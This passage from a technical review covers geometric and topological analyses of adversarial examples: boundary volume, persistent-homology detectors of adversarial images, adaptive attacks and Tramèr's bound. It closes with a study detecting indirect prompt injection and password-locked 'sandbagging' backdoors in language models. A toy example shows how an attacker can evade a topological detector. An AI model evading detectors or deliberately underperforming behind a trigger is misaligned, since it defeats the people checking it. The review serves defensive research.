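| VGG-16 | ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Adversarial images were less persistent in the larger networks, but the reverse was true in all three single-layer networks. These networks have flat or nearly flat boundaries, and attacking them required much larger changes, so the adversarial images probably ended up well beyond the boundary.

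The averages don't control for distance from the boundary. An attack that makes a minimal change stops just past the boundary, where an input would be less persistent than a natural image further away even if the boundary were flat. Measuring persistence along the line from a natural image to its adversarial version gives better evidence. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues plot an example in which the label changes from goldfinch to indigo bunting, and persistence drops sharply at the boundary. They take this as a sign that the boundary bends in favour of the natural label.

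They suggest that persistence could be used for detection but warn that adaptive attacks might defeat it. Their training term for aligning gradients with the data gave small gains. It raised accuracy under attack on a simplified version of MNIST, but they don't consider the gain against projected gradient descent, a strong iterative attack, large enough to call the network robust. Adversarial training helped much more.

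### The volume around the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues measure the size of the boundary. Thickening a surface by a small ε on each side gives a tube whose volume is approximately 2ε times the surface's area. They estimate this volume by sampling random points and counting how many lie within ε of the boundary. A point counts if the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every pixel by at most ε, can change its label, so the estimate is a success rate for very small attacks on random points.

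The exact formula, which Hermann Weyl published in 1939, contains topology as well as geometry. For a closed surface in ordinary space, the volume of the tube is

2ε · area + (4π/3) · χ · ε³,

where χ = β0 − β1 + β2 is the Euler characteristic. It is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a torus. The topological term is tiny when ε is small. For a sphere of radius 1 and ε = 0.01, it contributes about one part in 30,000. For image classifiers it disappears completely, because the boundary has 783 dimensions for MNIST and 3,071 for CIFAR-10, and a closed surface with an odd number of dimensions always has χ = 0. A difference in measured volume between two networks therefore reflects their geometry and says nothing direct about their Betti numbers.

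Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance, while the attack limits the largest change to any pixel. Burfitt and colleagues argue that this difference only multiplies the result by a constant. They calculate that for a random flat boundary the Euclidean distance averages about 0.80 times the largest pixel change, but the Euclidean length of a change can't be less than its largest coordinate. Their proof omits a factor of √n, and the correct ratio is about √(2n/π), or 44 for CIFAR-10. The ratio still varies very little, so their argument for a constant still holds. But a tube with a pixel limit of 0.0025, one of their settings for CIFAR-10, has a Euclidean radius of about 0.11. This radius is not obviously small, since nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images were within 0.1 of the boundary in the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues studied.

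Burfitt and colleagues measured volume mainly around the training images and around boundary points between pairs of training images with different labels. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting. Dropout reduces overfitting by randomly switching off units during training.

In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with the Adam optimiser, for example, the volume was smallest at a dropout rate of 0.3, while accuracy was highest at about 0.4. The volume between classes usually rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. The abstract's claim that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is therefore too strong.

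Results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On MNIST, the volume between classes fell with dropout under one optimiser and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of this volume, and on CIFAR-10 three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three minima. With two measures and several turning points in noisy data, some turning point is likely to fall near the best accuracy by chance. Burfitt and colleagues didn't measure adversarial robustness, so their results link volume only to accuracy.

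### Low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional space

These measurements don't explain why the boundary comes so close to images. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers an explanation based on codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the number of dimensions of the surface that the data lie on. A curve has codimension 1 in the plane and 499 in a 500-dimensional space. An accurate classifier needs correct labels only on the surface, but a classifier robust to changes of length up to ε needs correct labels everywhere within ε of the surface, a region with the full dimension of the space.

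They tested this on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, one per class, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. They trained on 1,000 points from each circle and averaged the results over 20 networks. As the codimension rose, two standard attacks succeeded with smaller and smaller perturbations. These perturbations pointed almost directly away from the data, and in codimension 100, 96% of them were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle.

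Robustness fell in this experiment even though the classes were two circles in every case. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both circles is the set of points at distance 2 from the central axis, and it always has the homology of a circle (β0 = β1 = 1). The homology of the data therefore can't explain the drop in robustness. The topology of the boundaries that the networks learned may have changed, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell didn't measure it.

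They also show why adversarial training, which trains the network to give the right label within a ball around each training example, needs so many examples in high codimension. If the data fill a flat two-dimensional sheet and the examples form a square grid whose balls just cover it, then by their formula the balls fill at most π/d of the layer around the sheet, where d is the number of coordinates. That is about 3% for d = 100 and 0.1% for d = 3,072. A network could therefore label every point in the balls correctly and be wrong almost everywhere else in the layer. In practice, networks usually generalise beyond the balls, so the calculation shows how much of the layer adversarial training leaves unconstrained but doesn't predict how often the network is wrong there.

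High codimension doesn't make vulnerability inevitable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, had essentially perfect accuracy on the adversarial examples made for the circle networks. On MNIST, it was 78% accurate on adversarial examples for which an adversarially trained network had 0% accuracy. But those examples were made to fool the network. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, it fooled that classifier and not the network.

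### How reach connects geometry and topology

The proof that nearest-neighbour classifiers can be robust depends on R, the shortest distance from the data to the points that are equally close to two classes. No decision boundary can stay further than R from all the data. If a point lies within ε of class A, it is at least 2R − ε from class B. If every point of class A has a training example of that class within δ, the nearest A-example is at most ε + δ away. The classifier therefore labels the point correctly whenever ε + δ < 2R − ε, that is, whenever ε < R − δ/2.

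The reach τ of the data determines how many samples the homology theorem needs. It is the shortest distance from the data to the points that have two or more nearest data points, whether or not these belong to different classes. The points that define R are a special case, so τ is never larger than R.

Together, the two results show that clean samples dense enough to recover the homology of the data are also dense enough to classify it robustly. The homology theorem requires examples within about 0.17τ of every data point, and 0.17τ is at most 0.17R. With clean samples that dense, the nearest-neighbour classifier resists every change up to about 0.91R, or 91% of the best possible distance. The converse fails because a class can have a small hole or a tight bend far from any other class, which makes τ small and the homology hard to recover even when R is large.

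For a trained network, the relevant quantity is the reach of its decision boundary. Suppose that the nearest boundary point to an image is at distance r₁ and that another boundary point lies at distance r₂ in a perpendicular direction. If the boundary has reach τ, a ball of radius τ that touches it at the nearest point, on the image's side, can't contain any other boundary point. By Pythagoras, this requires

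τ ≤ (r₁² + r₂²) / (2r₁).

Paiton and colleagues measured these distances. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the nearest point found was more than 0.1 away for 54 of the 100 images, and moving at most 0.25 along the second direction gave a wrong label for 95. At least 49 images meet both conditions, and for each of them the formula gives a reach of at most 0.36, provided the search found the true nearest point.

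The theorem for labeled complexes requires examples with opposite labels within 0.17τ of each other along the whole boundary to recover its homology from labelled images. For a reach τ of 0.36, this distance is about 0.06. According to Burfitt and colleagues, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.22 in some pixel, so they are at least 0.22 apart in Euclidean distance. If the network labels the training images correctly, they can't meet the theorem's condition. The boundary's closeness in several directions makes this network easy to attack and is also enough to rule out a guaranteed estimate of the boundary's homology from these images.

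A small reach does not by itself make a network vulnerable. The creases that give a ReLU network's boundary a reach of zero can lie far from all the data, without affecting any image's distance to the boundary. These creases occur with or without adversarial training, so a reach of zero cannot distinguish a robust ReLU network from a fragile one.

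## Detecting adversarial images from the topology of a network's activations

Estimating the homology of a decision boundary requires many points near the boundary, and image datasets rarely contain enough. A network's activations can be analyzed without this sampling, because its neurons and connections form a finite graph and passing an image through the network gives every connection an exact strength. Two research groups have computed the persistent homology of this activation graph for individual images to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. They measured the topology of the network's response to an image, so their results provide only indirect evidence about the decision boundary.

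### From an image to a set of neurons

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, start from the idea that an adversarial image gets the wrong label but still activates many of the neurons that its true class normally activates. Their detector works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network. The connection from neuron u to neuron v gets the strength |w·h|, where w is the connection's weight and h is the activation of u. The absolute value gives a strong suppressing signal the same importance as a strong exciting one.
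2. Keep only the strongest 1% of connections in each layer, because the full graph is too large to process.
3. Add the remaining connections to an empty graph, from strongest to weakest. A component is born when its first connection appears and dies when a new connection joins it to an older component. One component never dies, and its death is set at the strength of the weakest connection.
4. Keep the components whose lifetime exceeds a threshold λ.
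5. Compare the neurons in these components with the neurons that usually appear for each class.

The last step is to count how often each neuron appears in the long-lived components of a class's training images and rank the neurons by this count. An image's similarity to a class is the sum of the ranks of the neurons it shares with the class's list, divided by the length of the list. If the most similar class differs from the network's label, the rule flags the image as adversarial.

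Gebhart and Schrater's abstract describes the method in terms of the first homology group, which records loops, but the detector uses connected components. They also computed the loops and found them of little use. Connections in their network run only from one layer to the next, so the graph has no triangles to fill in a loop once it has formed. Every loop therefore lasts until the end, and its lifetime carries little information.

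### A five-neuron example

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The hidden units compute h₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + 6x₂, the score is ½h₁ − ½h₂, and the label is A when the score is positive and B otherwise. The image (1, 0.5) has score 0.25 and label A. Moving it to (0.95, 0.6) lowers the score to −0.075 and changes the label to B, so the moved image is an adversarial example. The image (0.5, 1) is an ordinary image of class B, with score −1.75. The table gives the strength of each connection.

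| Connection | Ordinary A | Adversarial, labelled B | Ordinary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Hidden 1 to output | 2.25 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Hidden 2 to output | 2 | 2.275 | 3.25 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

For the ordinary A image, a component containing input 1 and hidden 1 appears at strength 4, and another containing input 2 and hidden 2 appears at strength 3. The output joins the older component at 2.25. At 2, the connection from hidden 2 to the output merges the two components, so the younger one dies with a lifetime of 1. The last two connections only add loops.

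The example leaves out the component that never dies, because it ends up containing all five neurons for every image. For the ordinary B image, the component that dies contains input 1 and hidden 1 and has a lifetime of 0.5. The adversarial image is also labeled B, but its component contains input 2, hidden 2 and the output, a pattern close to A's, so the matching rule with λ = 0.4 flags it. This component also has a longer lifetime than the ordinary A image's, 1.4 compared with 1, and two connections instead of one. Gebhart and Schrater saw the same tendency in their real network and based another rule on it.

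### Results on handwritten digits

They tested the method on a network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, which classified 98.7% of MNIST digits correctly. They took 50 images and made nine adversarial versions of each, one for each wrong digit, using the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for small changes. In the weaker setting, the changes had an average Euclidean length of 1.83. In the stronger setting, the attack continued until the network gave the wrong label with high confidence, and the average length was 3.54. They trained the detector on another 550 ordinary images. Each test used the 450 adversarial images of one strength and 450 other ordinary images.

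Gebhart and Schrater present three detection rules. One compares the image's neurons with each class, as described above. Another flags an image whose average similarity to all classes is unusually high. The last has two versions, one using the average strength of the connections in the long-lived components and the other using their number. The table gives the best result for each rule.

| What the rule uses | Weaker attack: accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms | Stronger attack: accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
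|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching class | 86.4% | 20 | 102 | 92.5% | 6 | 61 |
| Average similarity to all classes | 88.5% | 58 | 45 | 93.8% | 11 | 45 |
| Average strength of connections | 93.1% | 29 | 33 | 95.0% | 15 | 30 |
| Number of connections | 96.9% | 10 | 18 | 98.4% | 0 | 14 |

The 98% accuracy in the abstract thus comes from applying the simplest rule to the easier attack. That rule uses homology only to decide which connections to count, and it ignores which neurons they join and which class the network predicted.

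The results also depend heavily on λ. For the weaker attack, the accuracy of connection counting falls from 96.9% at λ = 0.1 to 81.6% at 0.05, and above 0.1 the count for ordinary images drops to zero. The average-similarity rule falls from 88.5% to below 50% at the other three values tested. Gebhart and Schrater report accuracies for the λ that worked best on the 900 test images, which probably makes them too high. The 450 adversarial images come from only 50 originals, so they provide less evidence than 450 independent ones would.

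According to the text, adversarial images have a lower average strength than ordinary ones, but the printed rule flags images whose average is unusually high. Since the rule was over 90% accurate, either the description or the formula is probably reversed.

Even the best rule raises a false alarm on about 3% of ordinary images. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, about 97% of the rule's alarms would be false.

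### What larger networks added

In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) extended the analysis to four-layer networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and to a version of AlexNet for CIFAR-10. They trained a support vector machine to predict an image's class from its long-lived components alone, then applied it to 2,000 adversarial images, all of which the network mislabelled.

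| Data and activation function | Network's accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy from components on ordinary images | True class recovered from adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

These figures support the idea behind the 2017 detector, that the true class can still be recovered from the activations. But any classifier that the attack did not target may recover many of the true labels, as the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier did without using topology.

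Adversarial changes added connections to the long-lived components for every image in one of the small networks, for 89% in the other and for 80% in AlexNet. Gebhart and colleagues found that these connections did not match the ones that ordinary images of the target class use, as they should if the attack worked by imitating its target. They also found that the distance between the persistence diagrams of an original image and its adversarial version rose almost in proportion to the largest pixel change. The diagram therefore partly reflects how much the image has changed, which would explain why the stronger attack was easier to detect.

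They infer from the mismatch that decision boundaries are "sponge-like" just off the surface where real images lie. This is speculation, since they didn't measure the boundaries. A sponge has many tunnels, and the loop-filling experiments described earlier showed no sign of tunnels in trained image classifiers.

### Under-optimised edges

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, propose an explanation for why adversarial images look different inside a network. Pruning can remove most of a large network's weights without loss of accuracy. Goibert and colleagues suggest that the signal from an ordinary image travels through a small set of well-trained "highway" edges, while the signal from an adversarial image spreads over poorly trained edges.

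They measure this by comparing each weight W with its value before training, W_init. The magnitude increase of an edge is

|W| − |W_init|,

and the under-optimised edges of a layer are the fraction q with the smallest increase. This definition measures growth rather than how much training changed the weight. If three weights go from 0.4 to 0.01, from 0.4 to −0.4 and from 0.01 to 0.05, their increases are −0.39, 0 and 0.04. The last weight counts as the best optimised of the three, although training moved it least.

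The set of under-optimised edges is the same for every image, whereas Gebhart and Schrater select different edges for each one. Goibert and colleagues give each edge its strength |w·h| for the image, compute the persistence diagram of the components, and measure distances between diagrams. They then train a support vector machine on ordinary images only, so that it learns the range of normal diagrams and flags any diagram outside it. This is a fairer test than training on the attack used for evaluation.

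They compared the method with two established detectors that use no homology. One estimates the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of the activations from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from a class average, relative to the usual spread. The attacks were projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini-Wagner, and the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's output labels. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance.

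| Data and network | Edges kept per selected layer | Persistence diagrams compared with the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2.5% | Better on all three attacks |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 5% | Better on all three attacks |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet | 27.5% | Better on all three attacks |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 30% | About equal |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | Chosen separately for each attack | Better than LID on PGD; both nearly at chance on the other two |

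Most of the scores appear only in charts. For SVHN with PGD changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the AUC was 0.873 for persistence diagrams, 0.776 for LID and 0.712 for Mahalanobis distance. When the detectors also trained on adversarial images, the scores rose to 0.884, 0.835 and 0.772. On CIFAR-100, Goibert and colleagues lacked the pre-trained network's initial weights, so they selected the edges with the smallest final weights. That result therefore does not directly test their definition.

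They also fed the strengths of the same edges to a support vector machine as a plain list. This performed about as well as LID and Mahalanobis distance on the small networks but poorly on the larger ones, so homology seems to add useful information beyond the raw strengths. In the two simplest settings, however, counting the points in the diagram worked as well as comparing full diagrams.

### Do these edges cause vulnerability?

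Goibert and colleagues conclude that under-optimised edges are a source of vulnerability. Part of their evidence is that these edges gave better detection than well-optimised ones for a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Detection also worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on ordinary ones. Both results concern where a signal appears, but an attack could leave traces in edges that it doesn't need.

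Their only direct intervention was to prune under-optimised edges from one LeNet trained on MNIST and attack it with PGD. They report that pruning around 67% of the edges might make the network more robust. They tested only one small network and one attack, and pruning changes the classifier in many ways at once. They acknowledge that earlier work on sparse networks reached no clear conclusion about robustness.

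They also give a theoretical argument for ReLU networks. The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the sum, over all active paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. They argue that with fewer paths, the derivatives should be smaller and the network harder to fool. But the products can have opposite signs and cancel, so removing a path can also make a derivative larger.

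In the five-neuron network, for example, removing the two weakest connections, from input 1 to hidden 2 and from input 2 to hidden 1, changes the score from 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ to 2x₁ − 3x₂. The length of the gradient rises from 2.92 to 3.61, but the distance from (1, 0.5) to the boundary also rises, from 0.086 to 0.139, because the score at that point doubles. Pruning therefore made this image safer, the opposite of what one would predict from the theoretical argument and the gradient alone.

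### The route of an image and the shape of the boundary

Even networks that compute the same function can have different activation graphs. In the five-neuron network, multiplying the weights into hidden 1 by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves every input's score unchanged, so the boundary and all boundary distances stay the same. For the image (1, 0.5), however, the connections into hidden 1 now have strengths 40 and 5. Input 2 joins the oldest component at 5, hidden 2 at 3, and the output at 2.25. The component that previously lasted from 3 to 2 no longer forms, so the persistence diagram changes.

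The survey by Ballester and colleagues puts decision boundaries and internal activations in separate categories, and notes that activations have attracted the most papers. A detector based on activations can work well or badly whatever the Betti numbers of the boundary are. Its success is evidence about how attacks move images through a network, and the five-neuron example suggests that this may have more to do with distance than with holes.

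### Attacks aimed at the detector

Goibert and colleagues, like Gebhart and Schrater, tested only attacks designed to fool the classifier, not adaptive attacks, which also try to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detectors they studied by choosing attack goals suited to each. They concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

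Gebhart and Schrater cite that work but write that they "cannot envision a white-box attack" (one with full knowledge of the system) that would do much damage to their detector, because it uses the whole network instead of only its outputs. This seems too optimistic, because connection strengths vary continuously with the image and an attacker can calculate how they change. Persistence diagrams also have usable gradients, as the training penalty of Chen and colleagues showed.

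In the five-neuron network, the nearest wrongly labelled point to (1, 0.5) is 0.086 away. Near this image, the matching rule flags inputs labelled B for which 4x₁ is greater than 6x₂, since the component that dies then contains input 2. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by moving the image to a point such as (0.9, 0.65), where the label is B and the component that dies contains input 1 and hidden 1, as it does for an ordinary B image. The nearest such point is 0.139 away, so the rule makes the attacker move the image about 60% further but doesn't stop the attack.

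The match switches along the line 4x₁ = 6x₂, which is also the decision boundary of the pruned network above. In this example, the topological rule amounts to checking whether the full and pruned networks give the same label.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on an image detector that uses persistent homology. Goibert and colleagues tested attacks transferred from other networks, as well as the Boundary attack, which doesn't need gradients. These tests make it less likely that the results depend on one attack's use of gradients, but none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the curvature detector of Fawzi and colleagues either.

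The best available substitute is tests of detectors that trace an image's path through the network without using homology. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) identifies the neurons and connections that contribute most to a prediction and compares this path with the combined path of the class's training images. *Ptolemy* (2020), which also detects attacks from activation paths, includes adaptive attacks that push an adversarial image's activations towards those of an ordinary image. These attacks lowered detection accuracy, but the detector still caught them. The researchers describe their attacks as a best effort, so stronger ones may exist.

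### Why robust detection is as hard as robust classification

Detection looks easier than correct classification, because a detector can reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it seems. Suppose a classifier with the option to reject is robust at distance ε on some image x. This means that it labels x correctly, and that for every input within ε of x it either gives the right label or rejects. From it, one can build a classifier that never rejects and gives the right label everywhere within ε/2 of x:

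1. Given an input z, run the original system. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within ε/2 of z that it does not reject, and output the label of that input.

To prove this, suppose z is within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The original system gives only correct labels to accepted inputs within ε of x, so the output is correct. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

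The search in step 2 is usually intractable for a deep network, so the result doesn't produce a practical classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit current robustness more than computation does. A detector that is robust at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The theorem applies to any detector, including one that computes homology.

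Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. In the five-neuron network, a rule based on distance alone defends the image (1, 0.5) better than the topological rule does. Rejecting every input within 0.085 of the boundary would accept this image and force an attacker to move it about 0.17, compared with 0.139 under the topological rule.

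Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. If their claims were correct, 12 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than the best of the time. Two of the 12 are the detectors that Goibert and colleagues used for comparison:

- The reported results for LID imply at least 99% accuracy on MNIST under changes of Euclidean length 2.1, where the best classifier reached 72%.
- The results for Mahalanobis distance imply at least 81% on CIFAR-10 under changes of 10/255 per pixel, where the best reached 59%.

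Tramèr attributes the implausible claims mainly to a lack of adaptive attacks. For defences with a mathematical guarantee, published results for classifiers and detectors agree with the theorem to within about two percentage points.

The same check can be applied roughly to Gebhart and Schrater's results. Against the stronger attack, their detector had 3.1% false alarms and no missed attacks, and the network's own error was 1.3%. Subtracting these from 100% gives 95.6%, which Tramèr's bound implies as a classifier's accuracy at half the attack's distance of 3.54, or 1.77. Such a classifier would probably have far outperformed the 72% that Tramèr lists for the slightly longer distance of 2.1. The comparison is loose because 3.54 is an average length and not a limit. For the weaker attack, the implied accuracy is 92.5% at about 0.9, which is not obviously implausible. Goibert and colleagues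 report only AUC scores, and Tramèr notes that a single AUC doesn't allow a useful bound.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent work on activation graphs has largely replaced homology with learned models. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) record a graph for each image, with neurons or whole convolutional channels as nodes, and train a graph neural network to classify the graph as ordinary or adversarial. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy and AUC were above 96% on all six attacks when they trained and tested it on the same attack. They also trained it on attacks that use the network's internals and tested it on attacks that do not, and the reverse.

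None of the evaluation protocols that Ben Hmida and colleagues list includes an attack on the detector. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the largest limit among the CIFAR-10 detectors in Tramèr's list is about 0.1. Since larger changes are easier to detect, the high scores may not hold for changes that a person would miss. *DeepProv* (2025) uses similar graphs to find the neurons and layers that attacks affect most, as targets for repairing the network.

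*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) keeps the idea of a path but simplifies it, using only the similarity of an image's features from layer to layer. It reports 82.8% detection accuracy for a ResNet-18. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) still use Mahalanobis distance in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, but replace its estimate of the usual spread with one that is less sensitive to outliers.

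Adaptive tests have become common in newer detector papers. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) summarise a few stages of a network as the nodes of a small graph, and study how to reuse a detector when another network replaces the one it was trained on. They evaluate it on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN with four attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Their method had a higher overall AUC than training a detector from scratch, though the latter remained competitive with very little data. The comparison shows the value of reuse but doesn't establish how safe either detector is.

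*USAD* (2026), which tests statistically whether a set of inputs differs from ordinary data, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also include attacks on their own detectors. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't seem strong only because the attack was weak.

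*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies persistent homology to activation graphs to detect inputs unlike the training data, a task in which no attacker adapts to the detector. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) applies persistent homology to language models, but the "adaptive" attacks it tests were designed against other defences. The closest topological defence with adaptive results for images is *TopoReformer*, which reports keeping text-recognition models accurate under such attacks. It cleans every input before classification instead of flagging suspicious ones, so its results can't show whether an activation-graph detector would withstand the same attacks.

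## Topological signs of attacks on language and image-text models

The detectors in the previous section examine how one image passes through a network. A newer line of work takes many inputs, treats each one's activations at one layer as a point, and compares the cloud of points from ordinary inputs with the cloud from attacked inputs. Researchers have tried this on language models and on models that match images with text.

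Attacks on language models rarely fit the definition of an adversarial example. They add whole sentences to a prompt or tamper with training, so the attacked input need not be close to the original in any useful sense.

### A cloud of prompts

The main study, *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Aideen Fay, Inés García-Redondo, Qiquan Wang, Haim Dubossarsky and Anthea Monod, ICLR 2026), covers two kinds of attack.

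In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. Fay and colleagues took their prompts from TaskTracker, a dataset that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built for *Get my drift?*. Each prompt combines a user's request with a passage of text, which in poisoned prompts contains an extra task. The test set has more than 62,000 examples. Fay and colleagues analysed six models on it, from Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters to LLaMA 3 with 70 billion.

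The other attack is backdoor fine-tuning. They trained Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions about hazardous knowledge, so that each model answered wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Without the password, the model is "locked", which they treat as the adversarial state.

The analysis has five steps:

1. Record the activations of the prompt's last token at one layer. These are typically 4,096 numbers, so each prompt becomes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.
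2. Draw 64 samples of 4,096 normal prompts and 64 samples of 4,096 adversarial ones.
3. Compute the Vietoris-Rips persistence diagram of each sample, for connected pieces and loops only.
4. Summarise each diagram in 41 numbers. Thirty-five are averages, extremes, quartiles and standard deviations of the features' births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios. The rest are the number of features, their total lifetime and their persistent entropy, for pieces and for loops.
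5. Discard numbers that correlate strongly with one already kept, and train a logistic regression to tell normal samples from adversarial ones.

Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total lifetime is divided among the features. If feature i has a share p_i of the total, the entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i. Two loops with equal lifetimes have an entropy of 0.69, and two loops with 95% and 5% of the total have an entropy of 0.20.

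### Topological compression

Fay and colleagues call it "topological compression" when fewer, larger features replace many small ones. In a compressed point cloud, pieces merge at larger scales, there are fewer loops, and the remaining loops appear later and last longer.

Under prompt injection, pieces merged later in all six models. Five models had fewer loops, except at the last layer of Phi-3-mini, which had more. The number of loops in LLaMA 3 70B did not change in a consistent direction. Loops lasted longer in all six models, except at the last layer of Mixtral 8x7B.

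The table gives the average change from normal to adversarial samples at three depths. A positive number in the third column means that loops appear at a larger scale.

| Attack and model | Layer | Change in loops' birth scale | Change in loops' lifetime | Change in number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, Mistral 7B | 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −4 |
| | 16 | +0.24 | +0.005 | −155 |
| | 32 | +14.7 | +0.32 | −166 |
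| Injection, LLaMA 3 8B | 1 | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | −87 |
| | 16 | +0.32 | +0.008 | −18 |
| | 32 | +18.3 | +0.59 | −192 |
| Injection, Phi-3-mini | 1 | −0.001 | +0.0002 | −4 |
| | 16 | +1.78 | +0.05 | −49 |
| | 32 | +1.01 | +0.04 | +136 |
| Backdoor, Mistral 7B | 1 | +0.005 | +0.0002 | −27 |
| | 16 | −0.04 | +0.004 | −11 |
| | 32 | −14.6 | −0.65 | −9 |
| Backdoor, LLaMA 3 8B | 1 | +0.013 | +0.0005 | −3 |
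| | 16 | +0.05 | −0.002 | −135 |
| | 32 | +0.98 | +0.07 | −28 |

These are absolute differences, so the numbers of loops are hard to interpret without the totals, but the entropies allow a rough estimate of the relative change. If two diagrams have the same spread of relative lifetimes but different numbers of loops, their entropies differ by the logarithm of the ratio of those numbers. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the entropy is 0.194 lower for poisoned prompts, which suggests about 18% fewer loops. The same calculation gives about 20% at layer 32, and only 2% at layer 16 of LLaMA 3 8B. "Compression" therefore seems to be a moderate shift in most layers. The name is slightly confusing, because the poisoned points are more spread out.

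Much of the pattern comes from the spacing between points. The most informative summary at every layer of Mistral 7B was the average scale at which pieces merge. Pieces merge at the lengths of the edges in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points, so this summary is the tree's average edge length. For the six points on a circle in the first section, it is 1, and doubling the circle's radius raises it to 2 without changing the shape. Enlarging a cloud also makes its loops appear at larger scales and last longer, but it does not change the number of loops, so the loss of loops needs another explanation.

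The backdoor results are harder to reconcile with a single signature. At the last layer of the backdoored Mistral, loops appear earlier and die sooner in the locked state, whereas prompt injection has the opposite effect at the same layer of the ordinary Mistral. Logistic regression still separated the two states perfectly. Both attacks therefore leave differences that a classifier can find, but a detector trained to associate spread-out clouds with attacks would label these two states the wrong way round.

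### What topology adds to a linear probe

A linear probe separates two kinds of input along one direction in activation space. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained such probes on the change in a model's activations between reading the user's request and reading the passage. On six models, the probes detected injected tasks of kinds absent from their training data with an AUC above 0.99.

Fay and colleagues ran their own linear baselines on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts for Mistral 7B. The table gives test accuracy.

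| Method | What it classifies | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | One prompt | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear support vector machine | One prompt | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | One prompt | 87.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression on activations compressed by an autoencoder | One prompt | 74.3% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 100% |
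| Logistic regression on persistence summaries | A sample of prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They write that the persistence summaries generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the rows have different tasks, and classifying a large sample is much easier than classifying a single prompt. Suppose the mean of some measurement differs between clean and poisoned prompts by a tenth of its standard deviation. The best threshold then classifies a single prompt correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The average over 4,096 prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so a threshold on that average is right 99.9% of the time.

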